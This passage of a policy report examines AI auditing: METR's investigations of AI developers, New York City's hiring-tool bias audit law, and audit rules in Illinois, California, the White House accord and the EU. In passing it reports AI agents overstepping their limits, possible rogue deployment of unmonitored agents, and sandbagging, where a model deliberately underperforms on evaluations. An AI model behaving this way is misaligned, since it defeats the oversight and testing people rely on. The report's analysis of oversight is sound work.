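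Wijk and colleagues concede part of the criticism. They worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they acknowledge that this affected their judgement while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Their worry was reasonable, because a company that lets investigators in risks more public criticism than one that refuses them. But their admission shows that needing a developer's goodwill can influence a report even when nobody at the company asks for a change.

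The terms give readers little reason to doubt what METR published, much of which was unflattering to the companies. But because of the terms, readers cannot safely assume that a problem was absent just because METR did not mention it.

### Who decides whether the company acted acceptably

Neither of the two large investigations had an agreed standard for judging the companies. METR found that a small rogue deployment was plausible, but there was no rule on whether a company may run agents under those conditions. The seven questions about Hugging Face covered what the agents did and why, but not whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care. METR could go further in its review of Anthropic's research risks because it could compare the models with a warning threshold, although Anthropic had set that threshold itself.

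The findings also went first to the companies and then to the public, neither of which can both compel a developer to explain itself and penalise it. An authority with that kind of power became involved in November, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for allegedly endangering the public, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). A court can order a company to produce documents and answer questions, including questions the company would have kept out of a voluntary agreement.

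OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was about a problem faced by "every major AI lab". METR's May report gives this some support, since it found that agents commonly overstepped their limits, and it did not single out one company. But this does not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate, which METR had agreed not to examine.

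## New York City's hiring law: mandatory audits in practice

METR needed OpenAI's permission to investigate the company, but New York City's Local Law 144 was meant to take that choice away from employers. Under the law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses certain software to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and must publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that New York was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Researchers and state officials have since examined in unusual detail how the law works.

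### Who has to do what

The duty falls on the employer or employment agency that uses the tool, not the vendor that built it. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) lets an employer use such a tool on applicants, or on staff seeking promotion, only if an auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category and how each category fared. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

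The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Whether an employer needs an audit therefore depends on how it uses the program. An employer that gives the program's score 60% of the weight and an interview 40% needs one, while an employer that reverses the percentages does not.

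An auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. Auditors face no other entry requirement. The city has no list of approved auditors, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An employer may commission its own audit, or a vendor may commission one that several of its customers share. In either case, the company under scrutiny chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting factories did in Gujarat.

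The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a new violation, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. One auditor pointed out that the city might instead count each applicant as a separate violation, which would make the fines far larger.

### The impact ratio

The law's central measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 160 men and 100 women. The selection rates are 40% and 25%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625. The auditor repeats the calculation for each category of race and ethnicity, and for each combination of race and sex.

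Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice harms one group more than another, whether or not the employer intended it. The tool in the example falls well below that threshold and would have to put forward 128 women to reach it. The rule does not settle whether an employer has broken the law, because an employer may be able to justify a low ratio and may still discriminate with a high one.

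Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the 0.625 but deliberately sets no passing score, so the fourth premise, a standard for judging the result, is missing. The department's guidance states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer could therefore publish a ratio of 0.1 every year and still comply with the audit law. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and the department sends complaints about it to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

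The ratio can also change a lot with a single selection when a group is small. In an example in the city's rules, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives a ratio of 0.789. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been about 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids unreliable figures but often removes Indigenous applicants from the audit.

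Another weakness affects tools that score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women score above it, the impact ratio is 1, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 80 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) criticise the median in *Auditing the Audits* because employers set their own cut-offs.

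Finally, the ratio does not measure whether the tool chooses well. A program that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 in a large enough sample.

### Few employers publish an audit

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit, then emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything. The team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had both. Even among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, the team found 14 reports and 12 notices.

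These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

- The employer does not use such a tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
- It is still looking or waiting for an auditor.
- It has an audit but has decided not to publish it.
- It sends its notices to applicants by email or post.
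- It has put the documents somewhere hard to find.

An outsider cannot tell an employer in the first group, which has done nothing wrong, from one in the fifth, which has broken the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops, warehouses or restaurants.

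For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists between July 2023 and January 2024. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the rules said that vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition of the tools the law covers. Auditors complained of "huge loopholes", and one said that clients first asked whether complying was a good use of resources.

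There is also evidence for the fifth reason. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York. Hiding a bad result can be rational, because a published ratio of 0.625 could help a rejected applicant sue or attract a federal investigation. The city's fine for publishing nothing is modest and, as the state's auditors later found, unlikely to be imposed.

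Gerchick and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and, by November 2024, had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry survey found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but that figure may include companies that don't use it in a way the law covers.

### What the auditors had to work with

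The employer must obtain an audit, but the vendor often holds the data. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors cited trade secrets or non-disclosure agreements when asked for it, and one auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" to get what the audit required. Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and concluded that their tools could not be biased. One client without data on sex assumed a 50/50 split because the national population is roughly evenly split. Auditors also said people in the field guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city forbids it.

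The rules leave the choice of data largely open, and one auditor admitted that it would be easy to pick rows "that would give stellar results", but denied ever doing so. Groves and colleagues also learned that some employers had early audits done by another department of the same company and called that department independent, which the city's rules do not allow.

If an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor may use other employers' records or invented "test data". Test data appeared in 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. In some of these audits, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results revealed nothing about the hiring tool.

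Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on HireVue tools appear to include results from the same analyses. The law lets employers pool their records, which can make the figures for small groups more reliable. But a pooled figure cannot show how JetBlue treats its own applicants, particularly if the employers use different cut-offs.

### What the published ratios show

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues examined a smaller, earlier set and found only nine such ratios out of 386. The first figure is a share of audits and the second is a share of ratios, so the results are easier to reconcile than they look. A complete audit in the city's format has 23 ratios. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, the rate Wright and colleagues observed, about 42% of complete audits would contain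 at least one.

With so many small groups in each audit, some ratios will be low by chance, so the 53% does not mean that half the tools discriminate. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the low ratios Gerchick and colleagues found, the disadvantaged group was non-white and the comparison group was white. The other cases had no clear pattern.

Errors can also inflate impact ratios. The city defines an impact ratio as a group's rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so it cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which means those auditors had divided by a lower rate. This error makes every group look better treated than it was.

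Missing information matters even more. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and the rules only require the auditor to count these people and leave them out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. Suppose a tool selects 160 of 400 men and 140 of 400 women, and another 100 applicants have not stated their sex. If the men's rate stays at 40%, the women's ratio could be anywhere in this range:

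| The 100 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a published audit | 140 / 400 = 35% | 0.875 |
| All women, none selected | 140 / 500 = 28% | 0.70 |
| All women, all selected | 240 / 500 = 48% | 1.20 |

Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The method makes the extreme assumption that all the missing applicants belong to one group, which is unlikely. When they instead spread the missing applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. That is still high enough that a published ratio of 0.85 is not reassuring unless readers know how many applicants are missing.

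Some companies treated their audits as proof that their tools were unbiased. One vendor announced that its audit had kept its screening features free of "any biases", although the public version did not appear to state how many applicants were in each group. Another audit used only test data and showed every result in green. The law makes this kind of audit washing easier by letting companies draw their own conclusions from the results.

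### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. The Comptroller found the city's system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints, so the state's auditors tested whether a complaint would reach it. They called 311, the city's public information line, to report problems with hiring tools, and 75% of the calls were misdirected. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Most of the test calls did not appear in the city's records as complaints about hiring tools. The department had received very few complaints and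 had not tried to find out why. An applicant would struggle to complain about a tool that the employer had never disclosed, even if 311 directed every call correctly.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods, the quality of the audits and how employers had posted them. The department had a workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but used neither. The potential violations do not establish that 17 employers broke the law, and several may concern the same company, but the gap between the two reviews is hard to explain by differences of opinion alone.

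Both reviews covered only companies that had published something, so neither could have found employers that use a tool, skip the audit and post nothing. Those employers, if they exist, would be the worst offenders. The department's reply that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance is weak because it had barely looked where that evidence would be. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state's auditors concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

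The department blamed limited resources but accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, train staff, consult technical experts and ask employers for demonstrations of their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the state had found. The accepted changes should improve how the city handles the cases it receives, but the department turned down the changes that would have increased the number of cases.

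Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. DLA Piper advises employers on complying with the law. Both firms benefit if employers expect tougher enforcement, so the firms' forecasts deserve more caution than their accounts of the findings.

The forecasts gained some support in 2026. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave it more money, staff and technical capacity. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. It places hiring tools alongside pricing, subscriptions and chatbots, so the department will have to divide its attention among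 them. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a report on how such tools affect employees. More investigators could remove the department's main excuse, but the department still could not make an employer fix a biased tool, because the law requires only publication.

### Commercial auditors and nonprofit critics

Commercial firms did most of the required audits. The three most common auditors in the reports were Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI. Groves and colleagues list only one interviewee from a nonprofit, which certified audits instead of carrying them out. The commercial firms had the statistical skill for the calculations, and some used the audits to get clients thinking about bias for the first time. Many also sold advice, which interviewees said was more lucrative than auditing.

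A nonprofit auditor hired under the same law would have faced much the same problems, because the vendor would still have controlled the data and the employer could still have hidden the report. The commercial auditors described hidden reports and poor data to researchers who promised them anonymity, but the law did not require them to tell the city.

Nonprofits and universities had more influence as critics of the whole system. The ACLU led the analysis of the 116 audits and kept a public list of the reports it found. Two nonprofit research institutes, Data & Society in the United States and the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, interviewed the auditors. None of them needed employers' business, so they were freer to publish unwelcome conclusions. But they were not neutral. Some of the researchers behind *Auditing Work* had commented on the city's draft rules, and many civil-society groups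 had wanted a stricter law. Gerchick and colleagues published their data and code, which was the best available way to address this.

The critics could study only what employers chose to post, and they could not demand the department's complaint records or compel it to respond. The state's auditors could examine those records, and they built on the critics' work. The 32 companies in the city's review came from publications by Cornell and the ACLU, so the department had relied on outsiders to identify employers that had published an audit.

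Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file each audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency publish all the audits in one registry. Officials could then see when an audit had expired. Of the 25 audit reports from 2023 that the team found, only 13 were followed by one from 2024. A registry would not catch an employer that wrongly claims to be exempt, so Wright and colleagues would also change the law's definition to cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result.

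## Laws and pledges that require audits of large AI developers and platforms

New York City's law requires employers to publish their audits but not to send the results to the city. Laws and agreements for larger companies usually specify who receives the audit report. The fifth premise holds only if that recipient sees enough of the report to recognise a problem and can penalise the company for it.

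| Regime | Who is examined | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Promised access | Who receives the findings | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | The developer | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The public, a state agency and the attorney general, all with redactions | A lawsuit and a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
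| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2028 and 2029) | Companies that have an audit; neither law requires one | The company | None set | The company | No penalty for the company, but the audit can count as evidence in a lawsuit |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies that signed | The company | None set | A committee of the company's board | The board should make sure that managers fix the problem |
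| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Very large platforms and search engines | The company | Relevant data, premises and answers to questions | Regulators in full; the public with redactions | A written response, and possibly an investigation and a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Developers of general-purpose models | The European Commission | The model and, where appropriate, its source code | The Commission | Restriction or withdrawal of the model, or a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

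### Illinois: yearly audits from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required large developers to disclose how they manage safety, but Illinois went further by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

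The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audit works:

1. The developer publishes a framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, including risks from models that only its own staff use.
2. Each year it hires a third party to check whether it has followed the framework and met the law's publication rules.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The report also lists the auditor's methods, staff and conflicts of interest.
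4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) computing operations. A developer that learned to build an equally capable model with less computing power could keep it outside the audit. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and in which the model helps to make a weapon, acts harmfully without supervision or evades control. Harm from a chatbot that gave dangerous advice about drug doses to thousands of people, one at a time, would probably not qualify.

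Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and the law sets no cooling-off period for people who move between the two. The law allows payment but doesn't require it, so METR could carry out these audits without breaking its own rule against taking money from companies. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, which excludes firms with expertise only in accounting.

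The auditor has a legal right to the materials it needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. That right is a clear improvement on the voluntary investigations of 2026, which depended on an invitation. But the text does not expressly mention interviews or tests of the model, and the developer may insist that auditors read documents on its premises without taking notes.

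If an auditor found that a developer had left its AI agents unmonitored for a month, despite promising constant monitoring in its framework, the auditor would have to report the deviation. Before the attorney general saw the report, the developer could redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It would have to describe the kind of information it had removed and explain why, but a redaction on security grounds might be hard to challenge because details of a monitoring gap could help an attacker.

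The attorney general can ask for the report, but the law gives no right to a version without these redactions. A court could order the developer to produce the full text in a lawsuit, but the attorney general would first need enough evidence to sue. The law also gives the auditor no way to report directly to the state, and its whistleblower protections cover certain employees of the developer, not outside auditors.

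If the attorney general sued over the monitoring gap, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. A developer that skipped its first audit would face the same maximum, about what Brundage and colleagues expect a moderate-assurance audit to cost. Bad publicity and the threat of a larger penalty for a later violation may deter developers more than the fine itself.

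The penalty gives developers another reason to promise less, since a company that never promised constant monitoring would not have broken its framework. Illinois limits this tactic by requiring developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, but it lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

### California and Virginia: rules for auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026 that set up a system for approving and registering AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

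SB 813 creates the status of independent verification organisation (IVO) for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. Nonprofits and universities can qualify. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result.

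Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance. The reports do not cover its findings about particular companies, so legislators may never learn that an auditor found, for example, an unmonitored group of agents.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, the enacted version bars anyone who has not registered from offering, selling or conducting a covered audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. If the registry follows that definition, a newsroom that tests a product from outside will not have to register.

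Auditors on the registry may not seek or negotiate a job with a company while auditing it. That rule would have covered the job talks during METR's assessment of Anthropic. An earlier draft also required auditors to wait 12 months before joining a company they had audited or auditing a former employer. The enacted version replaced these waiting periods with a general ban on relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence. A general ban can cover friendships and investments that a waiting period would miss, but it leaves the agency with more disputes over what counts as a violation.

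Members of the public can report misconduct by an auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general. The audit report goes to the company that commissioned it, so the fifth premise fails unless another law requires the report to be shared or the company chooses to share it.

Under SB 813, a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm may consider that the system was audited to a recognised standard, but the audit does not decide the case. The provision does not mention the audit's result, so a company might cite a narrow audit as evidence that it took care. The injured person's lawyers could then ask what the audit had covered and found.

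Earlier versions of SB 813 were more ambitious and included two provisions that the final law lacks. A California State Assembly analysis describes a proposed state commission that would have published minimum standards based on the law and advanced standards based on the best emerging practice. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a still earlier draft in which certification might have protected developers from liability.

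Business groups opposed the registry for a different reason. At a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. She argued that a registry without such standards would encourage poor audits and create distrust. The timetable partly addresses this objection, since the criteria for IVOs are due a year before registration becomes compulsory. Those criteria will identify competent auditors, but they will not determine when an AI system is safe enough.

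Virginia has moved more slowly, and its HB 797 requires no audits. The law directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license IVOs and to recommend legislation, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The campaign group expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

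- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that managers deal with the problems.

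When an auditor reports directly to a board committee, managers have a harder time hiding a bad report, and directors can question executives, change budgets and dismiss the chief executive. But directors answer to the company's owners. If the committee learned that agents had gone unmonitored for a month, it could order a repair and tell nobody outside the company. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirement and states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

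Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text leaves open turning the measures into law later.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published several on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's statement that the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary,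 and there is no deadline for completing an audit, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The order of the deadlines will limit what the boards can learn at first. A company could hire its auditor on the last day of December, a month before it has to settle the standards for the controls the auditor will examine. Even a limited-assurance audit can take months, so some committees may have an auditor's contract but no findings to review at a January meeting.

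The accord also leaves the choice of auditor open. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with very different examinations. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from rules that favour accredited assessors, but she describes the gap accurately.

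State law might indirectly help enforce the promise. Illinois will prohibit large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer that announced an independent audit of its safeguards when no real audit took place could face a lawsuit there, although it could still truthfully announce a weak one. The accord in its current form cannot replace an Illinois audit, because the state accepts a federal alternative only if it requires audits at least as strict as its own.

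### Platform audits in the European Union

The EU already requires yearly audits, and the reports go to regulators that can enforce the Digital Services Act. Article 37 of the Act applies to the very large platforms and search engines that must also give researchers access to data. Each company pays an independent organisation to check whether it has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing and reducing the risks its recommendation system creates. The company must give the auditor relevant data and access to its premises, and answer its questions.

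As in Illinois, the company chooses the auditor, but the restrictions on the auditor are stricter. For 12 months before and after the audit, the auditor may not sell the company other services related to the matters it examines. It may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. These rules address some of the problems that Arthur Andersen had at Enron, but a company can still choose the firm it expects to be most agreeable.

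The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the auditor must recommend specific measures. The company then has one month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out those measures, or why it will not and what it will do instead. Employers in New York City, by contrast, do not have to respond to unfavorable findings.

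The company must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information from the public version but must send the complete version to the Commission and its home country's regulator. In Illinois, by contrast, the attorney general has a right only to the redacted report. The Commission can also demand documents, inspect premises and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

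The published audits therefore led platforms to give written commitments and justifications, but it is harder to trace a penalty to an audit. For example, an audit cannot have started the case that led to X's €120 million fine in December 2025. The Commission opened that investigation in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, before the platforms published their first audits that autumn. The Commission may still use audit reports to decide where to look next, but it has its own investigators and does not have to wait for an auditor whom the company pays.

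### Evaluations under the AI Act

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself when a company's documents do not establish whether it complies, or when the Commission needs to investigate Europe-wide risks. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. The company does not choose these experts, which removes the conflict of interest that remains under the other regimes.

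The findings go directly to the Commission, which can then require the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act allows fines from August 2026, including for a company that refuses access. In the example of the unmonitored agents, the Commission's own experts would have written the report, so the Commission would not have to persuade the developer to share one.

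In March 2026 the Commission published draft rules for these evaluations. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) supports many of them on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The draft would let the Commission examine a model's parameters and the computers that run it, with every level of access the company's own employees have. The Commission could also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators were testing. It could order interim measures against a serious risk, such as keeping a model off the market, before opening formal proceedings.

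Uuk argues for such access by citing METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3. METR warned that its tests could not rule out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A regulator with the same kind of access as METR might approve a dangerous model.

The draft is weaker on the independence of the experts. The Commission would consider their links with developers in the previous 12 months, but the experts would not have to declare their interests. The European Medicines Agency excludes from its scientific committees people who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Uuk wants experts to publicly declare their own interests and those of close relatives, have no current ties to any developer, and wait 12 months after the evaluation before joining one.

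But he would let experts come straight from AI companies until August 2028, because so few other people have the skills. This concession matters because the earliest evaluations will set precedents for later ones. It is easier to defend here than in a voluntary audit, because the Commission appoints the experts and would remain responsible for the decision.

The public would also see little of how the Commission uses its power to act, because the draft does not require evaluation results to be published, even in summary. If experts found a serious problem and the Commission did nothing, journalists and members of the European Parliament might never know. Uuk recommends publishing redacted summaries and letting researchers and civil society groups submit evidence during proceedings.

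Developers that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with two main exceptions. They can skip this if a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. They send the AI Office a report on each model, with any available reports from the evaluators. The developer still picks the evaluator, but under the code, unlike the White House accord, the results go to a regulator. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

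### Private verifiers or government inspectors

Supporters of IVOs argue that private bodies can hire experts and revise their tests faster than a government can. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They proposed that governments set the outcomes they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require companies to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the required outcomes.

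The events of 2026 support the argument about speed. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face within weeks, while Illinois will not require its first audit until 2028 and California's registry will not become compulsory until 2029. But METR could move quickly only because OpenAI invited it. An IVO needs a legal right of entry to investigate as quickly at an unwilling company. California will license IVOs, but it has not given them that right or specified the outcomes they should secure, which are the two parts of Hadfield and Clark's proposal that would give them authority.

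The Transparency Coalition compares IVOs to the accounting firms that check companies' books. It argues that an auditor that signs off on a fraud can lose everything, as Arthur Andersen did after Enron. But that risk did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's accounts. Investors eventually discovered the fraud because Enron ran out of money, but a weak safety audit might go unnoticed for years if no accident exposed it.

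Some supporters also have an interest in how the system develops. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, one of AVERI's donors, as the source of the bill. Fathom is a nonprofit and may be right about IVOs, but legislators should not treat its support and AVERI's as wholly separate endorsements.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights nonprofit, accepts that outside assessments can help but warns that poorly designed ones could overlook the harms that affect people most. It cites New York City's hiring law, which it considers too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Illinois's focus on catastrophes creates a similar danger. A developer could pass its audit every year while its products discriminated against job applicants, and customers might take the result as a general endorsement.

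An audit law could most clearly benefit companies at the public's expense by protecting them from lawsuits. If certification had shielded developers in California, an injured person could have lost a case because an auditor chosen and paid by the developer had approved the model. The enacted law avoids this by letting courts decide how much weight an audit deserves. Courts will need to examine the scope of each audit closely, because evaluations that measure what assessors intend are still notoriously difficult to build, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

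Others want government to do more of the examining itself. When the White House was reported in May 2026 to be considering oversight of pre-release tests, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the news as recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate", as Hardin (2026) reports in *White House working group on AI*. Government inspectors would not depend on developers for contracts, and they could have the legal power to enter without a developer's permission. A government that lacks the technical expertise can build it if it is willing to pay. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has more technical staff than METR has employees.

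The American version has been much weaker than Aguirre hoped. In May, several developers agreed to give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models, according to EY. An executive order in June set up a voluntary 30-day review for the models most capable of cyberattacks. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order does not let the government approve or block a release.

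Secrecy is another problem. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticises the order for placing the most important judgements inside an intelligence agency. Regulators who approve drugs or check vehicle safety use published criteria and leave records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. A classified review gives outsiders little to check and could let an administration pressure companies for reasons unrelated to safety.

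Under the AI Act, a public authority can use private experts without letting the company choose them. METR or another nonprofit could work for the Commission with legal backing for its access, and a developer could not end the examination by withdrawing its cooperation. However, the nonprofit would depend on the Commission's goodwill, and the draft rules do not guarantee that its findings would be made public.

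## Evidence that audits change AI systems

A regulator can receive a damning audit report and do nothing with it. A company can also repair a fault for reasons unrelated to the audit that found it. The sixth premise, that change results where the findings call for it, therefore requires evidence that something changed and that the audit helped to change it. Four kinds of change can follow an audit:

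- A technical fix alters what the system does. Anyone able to repeat the original test can check it.
- Withdrawal takes the system out of use. Outsiders can usually confirm it, but the owner may later introduce a similar system.
- A change in company practice, such as a new review committee or a refusal to sell to the police, affects future products and customers. Outsiders often have only the company's word for it.
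- A legal or regulatory act, such as an investigation, a court order or a new law, puts pressure on the owner. The system stays as it was until the owner responds.

### How to credit a change to an audit

Showing that a system changed requires measuring it the same way before and after the audit, which is difficult on a platform whose content changes daily. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat earlier tests of TikTok's recommendations. In one earlier test, automated accounts looked for videos about a sports event held that year, but TikTok was unlikely to recommend those videos a few years later. Auditors had also often failed to publish the videos that TikTok recommended to their accounts. Without those records, nobody can tell whether the algorithm changed or only the supply of videos did.

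A before-and-after measure still cannot separate the audit's effect from improvements that would have happened anyway. For that, researchers need a comparison group of similar systems that nobody audited:

effect of the audit = change in the audited systems − change in the comparison systems

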